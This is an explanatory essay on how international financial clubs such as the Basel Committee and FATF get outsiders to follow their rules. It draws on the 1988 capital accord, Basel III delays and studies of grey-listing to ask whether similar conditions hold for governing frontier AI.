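# What lets financial clubs bind outsiders, and whether the same conditions hold for frontier AI

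## How a few states can bind the rest

In international finance, a club is a small group of states that writes rules among its members and expects non-members to follow them. In one such club, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions agree on minimum standards for keeping banks sound (*About the BCBS*). In another, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), governments have agreed since 1989 on standards against money laundering and, later, against the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. FATF lists 38 member countries and jurisdictions, including Russia, which it suspended in February 2023, but it reports that over 200 jurisdictions have committed to its Recommendations. Most of the rest are outsiders, meaning states or firms that a club expects to follow its rules although they had no vote on them.

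The usual explanation for this reach is that the world's finance runs through a few places, outsiders cannot easily do without those places, and checking on outsiders is easy. A few countries also hold much of what it takes to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A club of those countries could bind everyone else only if similar conditions held for AI.

### Rules without legal force

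Neither club can pass a law. Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee has no formal supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. It relies on its members to write its standards into national rules. The FATF's *Mandate* (2019) states that it is not intended to create legal rights or obligations.

Both bodies decide by consensus among their members, while outsiders are consulted but have no veto. The Basel Committee runs a consultative group that includes non-member supervisors, supports a conference for supervisors from around the world every two years, lets some non-members observe its working groups, and normally gives the public 90 days to comment on a draft standard. Countries can't join just by asking, because the Committee considers how much their banks matter to international financial stability. That criterion is sensible for a body worried about financial crises,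 but it also tends to exclude the countries least able to refuse its standards.

A rule binds an outside state in this looser sense when its government or its firms follow the rule because they expect to be worse off ignoring it, even though no court could make them comply. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* treats the Committee as a source of "informal law" that non-member countries also implement widely. Passing a law is easier than enforcing it. FATF's reviewers grade both the laws and how well they work in practice, and its ministers call this "unprecedented and challenging work".

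### Hubs, dependence and cheap monitoring

A hub is a place or firm that handles a large share of a network's traffic. *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons 2001) gives figures on how concentrated finance was when the club rules spread. About 85% of foreign exchange transactions involved the US dollar. The American stock market made up nearly half of world stock market value, over 550 international banks operated in London, and American and British banks accounted for almost half of the payment messages among the G-10 group of rich countries. American and British regulators therefore had jurisdiction over institutions that nearly everyone else used.

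A hub becomes a chokepoint when whoever controls it can cut someone off from the whole network. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) borrows this idea from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, and treats a foreign-controlled conduit as a chokepoint if it is the only route for a critical flow, but not if there are several. That test seems too strict for clubs. If three conduits all lie in member states that act together, an outsider gains nothing by spreading its business among them, which is one good reason for the members to form a club.

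Dependence on access is what an outsider would lose by exclusion, after turning to its best substitute. A country that does a great deal of business through a hub may still depend on it little, if it can take that business elsewhere. Often it cannot, partly because of economic integration. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger model how specialisation and economies of scale produce the gains from trading with a dominant power and also make every other partner a poor substitute. They estimate that American power of this kind relies on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing. Clayton and colleagues point out elsewhere that both countries threaten foreign firms as well as governments.

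Monitoring cost is what a club spends to learn whether an outsider complies. In finance, others bear much of it. FATF members review one another, nine regional bodies run the same kind of review across most of the rest of the world, and private gatekeepers, especially banks, apply the rules to their own customers. The club can then look at what these reviews and checks find.

Substitutes weaken a club because outsiders lose less when they are excluded. Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant state's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the entire supply of an input, so the first steps away from total dependence remove much of that power. They estimate that diversifying a few key sectors would make countries much more secure without breaking up the world economy. However, *Hosting is not capturing* notes that a second supplier means redundancy and lost efficiency,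 and in Clayton and colleagues' model, diversification by many countries without coordination is wasteful for all of them.

A club can also fail because its members will not bear the cost of excluding anyone. In *Climate Clubs*, the economist Nordhaus (2015) lists the ability to exclude or penalise non-members at relatively low cost to members as one condition for a successful club. His clubs differ a little from Basel and FATF because he mainly wants to bring free riders in, but the condition still applies to them. In his model of climate agreements, a coalition without penalties on non-participants is stable only if it cuts emissions very little, while small trade penalties can hold a large coalition together.

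In 1988, Congress passed the Kerry Amendment, which directed the Treasury to negotiate with foreign countries so that their banks would record all cash deposits over $10,000 and give American investigators information in drug cases. If a bank refused, the president could shut it out of the US clearinghouse system, which banks use to settle dollar payments. Despite this strong leverage, the effort fizzled, according to Simmons. The Treasury opposed it, there were fears that foreigners would build their own clearing facilities or retaliate against American banks, and money laundering was too widespread to single out a few offenders for punishment.

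### When outsiders copy and when they need pushing

Hubs, dependence and cheap monitoring bear on whether a club can press outsiders. Simmons was after something slightly different, namely when it has to.

Her account begins with a dominant financial centre, chiefly the United States, that changes one of its rules for domestic reasons. The centre will keep the new rule whether or not others follow, because its home market is so large. She therefore does not expect a general race to the bottom, in which countries competing for mobile capital keep undercutting each other's rules, although small centres may undercut one another.

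How the rule spreads then depends on whether other jurisdictions gain by copying it and whether the centre suffers if they don't. (Economists call harm that one party's choice imposes on another a negative externality.) Simmons picked one area of financial regulation for each of the four combinations.

| | Outsiders gain by copying | Outsiders gain little by copying, or gain by diverging |
|---|---|---|
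| Centre suffers if they do not copy | Bank capital rules. Markets spread the rule and an international body gives technical help. | Money-laundering rules. The centre applies political pressure through a body that inspects and sanctions. |
| Centre suffers little | Accounting standards for companies selling shares. Markets spread the rule and international bodies hardly matter. | Information sharing to prosecute securities fraud. Little common regulation, perhaps deals between pairs of countries. |

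The first example is bank capital, which absorbs a bank's losses. Banks lend heavily to each other, so a badly capitalised bank abroad can cause trouble in New York. But foreign regulators had their own reason to copy the large countries' capital rules. Outsiders find it difficult to judge whether a bank is sound, and a recognised standard helps a good bank prove it. The head of Australia's central bank observed that once the large countries had adopted a standard, banks elsewhere risked "being perceived as somewhat inferior institutions". Capital rules of this type spread to many countries that had no part in writing them.

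With money laundering, the incentives are reversed. Bankers in Liechtenstein told a magazine that even mild duties to report suspicious activity threatened the country's basic competitiveness, and they were probably right. Each jurisdiction that tightens its rules also sends business to those that have not, so the few remaining havens can charge more. Pressing them one at a time mostly moves the money elsewhere. Simmons uses this to explain why the United States, after getting little from the Kerry Amendment, backed a multilateral body, FATF, which can assess outsiders and publicly name the deficient ones.

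Accounting rules could bind foreign companies without such a body. When Daimler-Benz restated its 1993 results under American rules to list its shares in New York, a profit of DM615 million became a loss of DM1.8 billion. Daimler accepted this because it wanted American investors, and the American securities regulator required American accounts from any company on a US exchange. Other European firms did the same for the same reason. The United States had little reason to object if a German company listed only in Germany and kept German accounts.

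The framework fits information sharing worst. Giving a foreign regulator confidential data brings a country no obvious market reward, and Simmons thought a refusal would do the United States little harm, so she expected little sharing. But by the end of 1997, American regulators had more than ninety bilateral agreements and similar arrangements on record, and she conceded that she had probably underestimated the harm. Regulators also found a new reason to share data after the British bank Barings collapsed in 1995. They realised that the exchanges in Singapore and Osaka had each held part of the information about its dangerous positions, and that no single authority had seen the total. Sharing data began to look like a way to prevent crises as well as to catch fraudsters.

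Simmons acknowledges that nobody has a good way to say in advance how large an externality will be. Analysts may therefore infer its size from the outcome, in which case the framework will always fit. With only one case per combination, the evidence also illustrates the argument more than it tests it. The question about incentives to copy seems more reliable than the one about externalities, since one can usually ask, before a rule spreads, who would make money by ignoring it.

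### Complying and still losing

Simmons argues that wide adoption of a rule does not show that the rule benefits its adopters. Smaller centres may adjust to an American decision to avoid something worse, and may still have preferred that the United States leave its rules alone.

Lloyd Gruber, another political scientist, makes the general version of this argument in *Globalization and Political Conflict* (2001). He supposes that some states would benefit from a new arrangement even if they were its only members, so they can "go it alone". Once they do, other states can no longer choose a world without the arrangement, even if they preferred it. Those states join because staying out would be worse, and they end up worse off than when they started, even though nobody has lied to them or made a mistake on their behalf.

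*Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power* (1999) argues that Italy and the United Kingdom would have preferred the earlier floating exchange rates, and entered the European Monetary System, which limited movements between European currencies, only because France and Germany could proceed without them. *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999) makes a similar case about the North American Free Trade Agreement, arguing that the Canadian and Mexican governments intensely disliked the agreement but joined it "without in any way being bullied or coerced".

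Claims like these are hard to establish because they depend on what governments would have chosen in a situation that no longer existed. The wider theory is also disputed. Rosecrance's *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?* credits Gruber with new insight into why states join such institutions but disputes his explanation for why the institutions have multiplied and why states so seldom band together against the strongest. Neither objection undermines the narrower logical point that a state can join voluntarily and still lose out. FATF's 200 commitments are therefore evidence about the choices governments faced, but little evidence of whether they are glad the rules exist.

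Acting alone works for a club only if its members benefit from their rule whatever outsiders do, as was the case with American accounting standards. A handful of havens can undermine money-laundering rules for everybody, so there the club has to deliberately put states that stay out at a disadvantage.

### A simple test

A small inequality can hold these pieces together. It is an illustration made up for this purpose, with invented numbers, and comes from none of the authors above. An outsider complies if

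p × L > C

where p is the chance that the club catches the outsider breaking the rule and then excludes it, L is the outsider's loss from exclusion after it has turned to substitutes, and C is the cost of complying, including the business it gives up.

Suppose access to the club's markets is worth 5% of an outsider's GDP, the probability p of losing that access by refusing is 0.5, and the cost C of complying is 0.6% of GDP. With no substitute, the expected loss from refusing is 2.5% of GDP, so the outsider readily complies. If a substitute replaces 60% of the access, the loss L falls to 2% and p × L is 1%, so the outsider still complies. If the substitute replaces 80%, L is 1% and p × L is 0.5%, which is less than C, so the outsider refuses. The club can make the outsider comply again by raising p to 0.9, which raises the expected loss to 0.9%.

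With these numbers, the outsider refuses to comply once the substitute covers 76% of its access. Better monitoring and firmer resolve can raise that threshold to at most 88%, where the outsider would lose no more from certain exclusion than from complying. Above 88%, the club has to make its rule less burdensome or do without the outsider.

p is the chance of catching an offender multiplied by the chance of excluding an offender who is caught. A club that catches nine offenders in ten but excludes only half of those it catches has a p of 0.45, and more inspectors would barely raise it. The Kerry Amendment had trouble with exclusion. C can also change. A banking haven gives up more business by complying as rival havens close. If C doubled to 1.2% in the example, the outsider with the 60% substitute would refuse too. A country whose banks gain in reputation by following bank capital rules may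 have a C below zero, and would then comply without a threat.

The same arithmetic illustrates Gruber's point. The outsider with the 60% substitute loses 0.6% of GDP by complying and can expect to lose 1.0% by refusing. It lost nothing before the rule, but that option is gone, so the test compares only complying and refusing.

The inequality is only a rough guide because it treats a country as a single decision-maker. The bankers who would lose secretive customers and the exporters who would lose access to dollars are different people, and the bankers may have more political influence.

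### Access that can end, and copies that cannot come back

L depends on the club having something left to withhold. A provider can withdraw a service that it must supply again each day, such as settling a bank's dollar payments. Some goods give similar leverage because buyers use them up and need more. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton and colleagues, 2026) includes both Chinese threats to restrict rare earths and American freezes on access to financial markets among its examples of economic leverage. But an outsider that has a copy of a blueprint can keep using it after the club cuts it off, so L shrinks to the value of the updates and support the outsider would have received.

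AI has both kinds of good, and telling them apart requires a few terms. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models, measured in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model does well at its task. The resulting numbers are the weights, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model. A developer can keep the weights and let customers use the model over the internet (a hosted model) or publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model).

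Users of a hosted model or rented cloud compute depend on continuing access, much as banks do with dollar clearing, whereas anyone who downloads a model's weights keeps a copy. A buyer also keeps the chips already delivered, but they age, and it needs more of them to keep up. Governments can also act at several points further up the supply chain. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes countries that have a near-monopoly over refining an input and exercise that power through export licences. Such controls may keep some of their force even after a model's weights have spread, since outsiders still need compute to run them.

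## The 1988 Basel capital accord

A bank's capital is the part of its funding it does not have to pay back, mainly shareholders' money and profits it has kept. When borrowers default, the losses come out of capital first, and depositors lose money only once it has run out. Banks have a reason to hold too little capital, as Prabhakar explains in *Varieties of Regulation* (2013). Holding less raises the return to shareholders, and much of the damage from a failure falls on other people.

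The 1988 accord required internationally active banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. The weights depended on the type of borrower. Oatley, in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, gives them as zero for governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 20% for banks there, 50% for mortgages and 100% for ordinary companies. An invented bank with assets of 100 might look like this:

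| Asset | Amount | Weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of OECD governments | 15 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to OECD banks | 25 | 20% | 5 |
| Mortgages | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Loans to companies | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| Total | 100 | | 50 |

This bank needs capital of 4, which is 8% of 50. At least half of that must be equity and disclosed reserves (Tier 1). The rest can be weaker capital (Tier 2), such as debt that a failed bank repays only after paying its other creditors.

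Suppose the bank has 5 of capital and has borrowed the other 95. Its ratio is 10%. If companies default on loans worth 3, capital falls to 2, risk-weighted assets fall to 47 and the ratio drops to 4.3%. Depositors haven't lost anything yet, but the bank has to find new capital or shrink. The bank could also break the rule without losing any money, by selling its government bonds and lending the 15 to companies. Its risk-weighted assets would then rise from 50 to 65, and its ratio would fall from 10% to 7.7%.

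### A deal between two regulators

Prabhakar reports that the capital ratio at major US banks fell from 8.1% in 1960 to 5.8% in 1980. Several Latin American governments then became unable to service their debts. According to Oatley, the nine largest American commercial banks had lent the equivalent of 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil alone. In 1983 Congress told regulators to set capital requirements, and told the Federal Reserve and the Treasury to encourage other countries to strengthen theirs. Simmons traces the American reform to a different crisis of the 1980s, among the savings and loan associations that financed housing.

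The Federal Reserve wanted to weight assets by risk but could not win agreement at home. The federal deposit insurer and the main bankers' association opposed the idea, and Vice President Bush had recently proposed taking away most of the Fed's role in bank regulation. Prabhakar argues that the Fed therefore sought an international standard, which rival American agencies would have to accept or else embarrass the United States.

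In September 1986 the Fed's chairman, Paul Volcker, approached Robin Leigh-Pemberton, governor of the Bank of England, at a dinner in Leigh-Pemberton's home. The Bank was also at risk of losing its regulatory powers. By early 1987 the two central banks had agreed on a common definition of capital, a set of risk weights and a formula that also covered off-balance-sheet commitments. Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, complained that the deal violated Community law.

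Simmons cites some accounts in which Japan, Germany and France then accepted the Anglo-American framework with minor changes because they feared their banks would otherwise fall short of the standards in New York and London. That is Gruber's mechanism, with the United States and Britain as the states that could go ahead alone.

But it fits Germany badly. German law already recognised only equity and retained earnings as capital, and the accord would require banks to hold 4% in that form. In Prabhakar's figures, the three big German commercial banks already had equity ratios between 4.3% and 5.9%. German officials thought the Anglo-American definition of capital was too loose. They won a stricter definition and a low risk weight for a popular type of German mortgage bond, but even then they agreed only not to block the accord.

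Japan had more to lose, and its negotiators wanted banks to count up to 70% of their unrealised investment gains as capital. They had to settle for 45%. The two financial centres could force the subject onto everyone's agenda, but they could not dictate the text because the committee works by consensus.

The G-10 central bankers adopted guidelines in December 1987 and gave their banks until 1992 to reach the minimum. Bargaining over details continued into 1988, and Prabhakar says the accord was concluded at a meeting in Tokyo that October. By the end of 1993, the internationally active banks of the G-10 exceeded the minimum, often by a wide margin.

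### What 129 countries declared

According to Quillin, over 100 countries had implemented the accord by the late 1990s, although it had no enforcement mechanism and nobody had made a systematic political effort to spread it. Simmons cites a survey by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee. By 1994, all 129 countries in the survey had capital requirements of some kind, and 92% weighted assets by risk using a Basel-like method.

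Her source for these figures is a speech by the Committee's own chairman, and she allows that they may be exaggerated. They also describe only rules, and a government can adopt an 8% minimum without any bank becoming safer. If the invented bank above never acknowledges its 3 of bad loans, it keeps reporting a ratio of 10% when the true figure is 4.3%. Only a supervisor with the staff and independence to inspect the loans would find out. When Indonesia set out to bring its banks up to 8% after the Asian financial crisis, the estimated cost was nearly 15% of GDP.

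Even an accurately reported capital ratio can mislead. Oatley points out that loans to a top-rated company and to a heavily indebted start-up carried the same risk weight, so banks had a reason to prefer the start-up, which paid more interest. Banks also repackaged their better loans as securities to get them off the balance sheet, which left the worse ones behind. The Federal Reserve estimated that securities used for this kind of avoidance came to over a quarter of total assets at the ten largest American banks. The ratio was easy to monitor, but it became a poorer guide to safety as banks learned to work around it.

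The Committee's later standards are far more complicated, and outsiders have adopted them more selectively. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (Jones, 2020), which draws on case studies of eleven developing countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, reports that very few regulators in such countries have adopted the newer standards in full. Some have adopted selected parts, and others still use rules modelled on the simple standards of the 1980s.

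### Why the accord needed little force

Lenders charge a bank more when they know it is short of capital, because they are more likely to bear its losses. The reputation a bank gains by meeting a recognised standard can therefore lower its borrowing costs.

Whether this works depends on how much of the bank's borrowing comes from lenders who pay attention to the ratio. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the bank with 5 of capital replaces 1 of its borrowing with new equity, and that equity costs it 8 percentage points a year more than debt, or an extra 0.08 a year. If reassured lenders charge 0.1 percentage points less on the remaining 94 of borrowing, the bank saves 0.094 a year and comes out ahead. But if only 20 of its borrowing comes from lenders who pay attention to the ratio, and the rest comes from depositors who do not, it saves 0.02 and the rule costs it money.

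Jones finds, broadly, that large banks that want foreign investors tend to favour the international standards, while small domestic banks oppose them. Politicians who want to direct credit themselves often resist as well. When Iran emerged from economic sanctions in January 2016, the governor of its central bank took only three days to promise a quick move to the latest standards. Foreign companies were eager to do business there but saw the banks as a weak point, so the Basel Committee did not need to threaten Iran.

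Market pressure was not the only reason countries adopted the Basel standards. Simmons judges that it mattered far more than organised political pressure, but some of her examples don't fit that view well. Indonesia, South Korea and Thailand adopted Basel targets while borrowing from the International Monetary Fund, which brought up the standards in every discussion of their economic plans. It is hard to know what they would have done under pressure from investors alone. Ward (2002) thought the successor accord unsuitable for many developing countries but concluded that their policymakers had "little choice" about implementing at least part of it.

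Accounting standards, such as those Daimler accepted for its New York listing, spread more directly, because the American regulator could check a company's accounts before letting its shares trade. Germany did not have to change its law, and investors did not have to agree that American accounting was better. When the German conglomerate Veba adopted American standards in 1996, its chief executive explained that "we all have to play by the same rules".

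Control of access was enough with the American exchanges because each company wanted something that only they could provide, but the rule reached only those companies. The Basel capital standards reached even banks that had never done business abroad, because their governments cared what foreign investors thought of the whole banking system. AI rules could spread this way only if customers or investors rewarded developers for following them.

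### Who paid for the accord

Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, conclude that domestic politics motivated the accord, and that politicians sometimes design international institutions to move wealth from one group to another. They reject the usual account, which presents the accord as a remedy for the shared danger that one weak bank can bring down others.

In Oatley's later, more detailed account, the International Monetary Fund needed more money to contain the Latin American crisis, including $8.4 billion from the United States. Congress agreed but wanted tighter bank regulation in return. American banks protested that higher capital requirements would lose them business to foreign rivals, especially the Japanese. Congress then tied the higher requirements to an international agreement, so that foreign banks would have to meet them too. On this reading, agreement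 came only after the United States used its financial market power to rule out the status quo. Oatley and Nabors call this "redistributive cooperation".

A good deal of evidence supports this. Japanese banks' share of the assets of the world's twenty largest banks rose from about a quarter in 1981 to 70% by 1988. The accord's second official aim, as quoted in a critique from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, was "diminishing an existing source of competitive inequality among international banks".

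Prabhakar disputes the idea that Japan was a victim. Japan's finance ministry had wanted risk-based capital rules, but the country's large banks opposed them, so the ministry welcomed foreign pressure as cover. The Fed readily let Japanese banks count part of their unrealised gains as capital. He also argues that complying would cost Japanese banks less each year than American ones, because they could raise equity more cheaply.

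These points are better evidence of who bore the costs than of what Congress intended, because Congress could have meant to burden foreign competitors and misjudged who would pay. Prabhakar and Oatley also agree more than they first appear to, since both trace the accord to conflicts inside the United States.

Neither account has much to do with outsiders, who took no part in the negotiations where Japan and Germany won their concessions. The risk weights put some of them at a disadvantage. Banks had to hold capital against loans to governments outside the OECD but not against loans to OECD governments, which made lending to non-members more expensive.

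### Basel III in 2026

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Committee wrote tougher standards, Basel III, and completed the last major revisions in 2017. The United States has still not put those revisions into force. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), American regulators proposed a version in 2023 that they expected to raise capital requirements for the affected banks by 16%, and a softer one in 2024 that would have raised them by 9% for the most systemically important banks.

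In March 2026 federal banking regulators issued new proposals, which Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame, Take Two* (2026) describes as a do-over after nearly three years of controversy. The main proposal covers banks with at least $700 billion in assets (Orrick, *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework*, 2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) expected the package to modestly reduce capital requirements for large banks but leave capital well above its pre-crisis level. On 1 December the Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, Reuters, 2026).

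Britain calls its version Basel 3.1. In November 2026 its banks were still working out how the rules would affect them. Lloyds expected to gain, while Barclays faced an increase in its risk-weighted assets (Mok, 2026, *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes*). The British regulator has had difficulty matching American changes to the rules for trading losses, according to Wilkes (2026), in *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves*. Specialists told Wilkes that small differences in the American text together give banks a stronger incentive to use their own risk models. Separately, the Bank of England cut its benchmark for Tier 1 capital across the banking system to around 13% of risk-weighted assets, while warning that several shocks might hit at once (Holloway, 2026, *Bank of England Capital Rules Eased as Stability Risks Mount*).

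When a major financial centre delays its own rule, other countries have less reason to adopt it. Members that move first put their banks at a disadvantage, as American bankers complained in the 1980s. A bank from a non-member country gains little reputation by meeting a requirement that the largest New York banks do not meet. If Britain, a founding member with a huge financial centre, adjusts its rules to what the Fed does, smaller countries have good reason to wait for the Fed as well.

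The damage is probably limited to the newest rules. The United States had not implemented the previous version, Basel II, when the financial crisis began in 2007, and outsiders kept adopting parts of the Committee's standards after that. The current delay affects the rules on how banks measure their risks, and banks must still hold capital against those risks.

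## The Financial Action Task Force and its lists of deficient countries

Money laundering disguises the proceeds of crime by passing them through ordinary-looking transactions. Rules against it mostly require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. This costs a bank money and drives away some customers, including honest ones who value their privacy. A bank with plenty of capital can borrow more cheaply, but lenders have little reason to reward a bank for turning deposits away.

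Havens that refuse strict rules also gain as others adopt them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten equally large havens share 100 a year in fees from secretive customers, so each earns 10. If five adopt strict rules and their customers move to the rest, the remaining five earn 20 each. The last haven to refuse would earn all 100, so a club needs a penalty large enough to make even that haven adopt the rules.

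### From the Kerry Amendment to FATF

The Kerry Amendment threatened to shut foreign banks out of dollar clearing, but the United States was unlikely to do that to a bank just for keeping poor records of cash deposits. Cutting off a big foreign bank would have hurt the American banks that dealt with it. It might also have led other countries to build rival clearing systems, as people feared, which would have weakened later American threats.

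In 1989 the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, and the European Commission created FATF. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) lists eight other countries that joined them, including Switzerland and Luxembourg. Both were known for bank secrecy, so the club brought in some of its likeliest opponents early. FATF started with a one-year mandate to compare ways of fighting drug money. Its members at first rejected a blacklist and relied on reviewing one another's laws. In 2000 they first tried to enforce their standards with a list. They revised the approach repeatedly and have used roughly the present system since 2010.

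This system requires much less of its members than the Kerry Amendment required of the United States. In most cases no government has to cut anyone off. FATF publishes the names of deficient countries, and private banks decide how much business to do there.

### How a country gets onto a list

FATF or one of its regional sister bodies evaluates each country roughly once a decade. As Lagarda and Verastegui describe the process, the FATF secretariat sets a timetable at least six months before the evaluators visit. It then confirms a team, typically five experts from countries that have volunteered, including specialists in law, finance and law enforcement. The country has to show that its laws meet FATF's standards and work in practice.

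The team spends about ten working days in the country. Over at least the next 27 weeks, the team writes its report, outside reviewers comment on it, and the country disputes ratings it considers unfair. The plenary, FATF's decision-making meeting, then settles the wording. For example, evaluators visited Canada in November 2025, according to FATF (2026), and the plenary adopted the report in June 2026.

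A country with serious deficiencies can usually stay off FATF's black list by committing to fix them by agreed deadlines, which places it on the *grey list* (2026) instead. The black list is for countries that have made too little progress or shown no will to reform. FATF asks governments to make their banks run extra checks on dealings with black-listed countries and, in the worst cases, to impose countermeasures that restrict or end transactions.

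Grey-listing doesn't restrict any transactions, but it can still change a bank's calculation. Suppose a bank earns $500 a year from a small exporter's account and expects a $10 million fine if the exporter turns out to be a launderer. If the bank puts that risk at 1 in 25,000 a year, the expected fine is $400 and the account is worth keeping. If the grey-listing of the exporter's country leads the bank to double its estimate, the expected fine is $800 and the bank closes the account. The exporter may be entirely honest, and no official decided to exclude them. (The numbers are invented, but the lopsided incentive is real: one bad customer can cost far more than a good one brings in.)

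The same reasoning applies to whole banks. A bank in a small country usually makes and receives international payments through larger foreign banks, called correspondent banks. If a correspondent decides that the relationship is no longer worth the risk, all the small bank's customers are affected.

| Step | What happens | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The country assembles documents and data to show that its system works | The country under review |
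| Visit and report | Experts visit, then draft and revise a report | Governments that lend the experts, and officials of the country under review |
| Decision | The plenary settles the report and decides whether to list the country | FATF members |
| Follow-up | The country carries out its plan and reports progress until FATF is satisfied | The listed country |
| Daily checks | Banks screen customers and payments | Banks, which can pass costs on to customers |

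The governments in the club therefore pay for only a small part of the monitoring. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), a report by a coalition of public authorities, banks and other groups, puts total spending on compliance at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Banks in the member countries presumably pay a large share of that. A club that relies on private firms to do its checking must be able to regulate them, and they must earn enough to absorb the cost.

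### The lists after October 2026

On 30 October 2026, at the end of its latest plenary, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from its grey list. The June list had 22 names, and nobody reported any additions in October, so 18 presumably remain. They include Nepal, Syria, Venezuela, the British Virgin Islands and Vietnam. FATF warned Vietnam about slow reform, as Ghosh and Strohecker reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026).

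The black list still consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. According to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea but only for enhanced checks on Myanmar. Iran and North Korea are poor evidence of a FATF listing's effects because both also face heavy government sanctions.

The system worked roughly as designed on Monaco, a rich financial centre. FATF put Monaco on its grey list in June 2024 and by mid-October 2026 had found its action plan substantially complete (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026).

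British law used to require banks to apply enhanced checks to customers from any country on either list, according to AAT Comment's *Updated list of high-risk and other monitored jurisdictions as of February 2026* (2026). Since 30 June 2026 it has automatically required these checks only for countries on the black list, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). Banks must still apply them wherever they judge the risk to be high. In the United States, the Treasury's financial crime unit tells banks to consider FATF's position when they review their own policies.

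The British change may show how much FATF's power over grey-listed countries depends on members' laws. If British banks go on treating those countries as they did before, the list itself was probably influencing them. If they become less strict, much of their earlier caution came from the legal duty, and FATF's power depended more on members' laws than its supporters thought.

### Whether a listing costs a country money

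Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that a FATF listing leads governments to reform through what she calls market enforcement. In her account, the listing gives banks and investors credible information about risk in a country, so they move money elsewhere, and the government reforms to get it back.

Other researchers have looked for harm from listing using different data. Collin and colleagues (2016) counted payments, and Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied capital flows. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024) reran Morse's analysis with more countries and then tried other measures. Lagarda and Verastegui combined several types of data to try to explain why earlier results disagreed.

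| Study | Data | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Collin and colleagues | Monthly payment messages on SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions | 7–10% fewer payments received, no consistent change in payments sent |
| Morse | Cross-border bank liabilities, 2010–2015, for 10 listed and 39 other countries | A fall of about 15% |
| Kida and Paetzold | Capital inflows, with a statistical procedure selecting the control variables | A fall of 7.6% of GDP |
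| Case-Ruchala and Nance | Bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment and World Bank aid | No statistically significant effect on any of the four |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Capital and banking flows for 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed at some point | Inflows down 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, with 40–70% recovered after delisting |

These numbers are in different units. Morse's 15% is a share of what foreign banks and their counterparties already have outstanding, while the figures given as shares of GDP are changes in new money coming in. For a country with an annual GDP of 100, a fall of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP is a loss of 0.3–0.65 in one quarter, or 1.3–2.6 if it lasts a year. Kida and Paetzold's estimate is still three to six times as large as that full-year loss.

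Part of that gap may arise because Lagarda and Verastegui measure only the change in inflows at the listing date. Bankers can often see a listing coming, since the evaluation takes more than a year and produces bad news along the way. A comparison of flows just before and just after the listing would miss any earlier pullback. Lagarda and Verastegui find that inflows drop by 1.2–1.4 percentage points at the listing date, and attribute the drop to banks' automated compliance systems, which typically update a country's risk rating only when FATF publishes its decision.

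Their broader estimates of 1.3–2.6% cover the quarters around the listing, so they include some of the earlier adjustment. The difficulty with these estimates is working out what would have happened without the listing. FATF lists countries because their institutions are weak, and weak institutions also put off investors. Flows into poorer countries also depend on American interest rates and commodity prices. Lagarda and Verastegui let an algorithm choose among many such variables, which is better than choosing a few by hand, but it can only adjust for what is in the data. Because the flows are measured quarterly, anything else that happened in the same quarter could also contribute to the jump at the listing date.

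### The missing countries

The dispute between Morse and her critics is mainly about which countries are in the sample. Case-Ruchala and Nance reproduced her result, then noticed that her statistical software had dropped most countries because they lacked figures for at least one of her control variables, such as public debt or the money supply. Only 10 of the 47 countries that FATF listed during the period were left.

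When they removed the control variables and kept the same small sample, the effect barely changed, so the controls weren't contributing much. Dropping the controls also let them bring back the countries with missing data, giving 47 listed countries and 88 that FATF never listed. In this larger sample, the estimated fall shrank to between 2% and 3% and was no longer statistically significant. When they instead filled in the missing figures with statistical estimates, the effect was slightly positive but also not significant.

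Another problem is that FATF lists countries at different times, so the standard method can compare newly listed countries with ones listed earlier. This comparison can mislead if the effect of a listing changes over time. Case-Ruchala and Nance switched to a newer method that estimates the effect separately for each group of listings and then averages the results. Using listings from 2010 to 2020, they still found no significant effect for any type of money.

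That seriously weakens the 15% figure, but it doesn't show that listing is harmless. The newer method estimates that listing reduces quarterly bank liabilities by about 9% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% fall to a 26% rise. Morse's estimate lies well inside that range. The simpler comparison with all 135 countries is much more precise and largely rules out a fall of more than about 6%, but it uses the older method.

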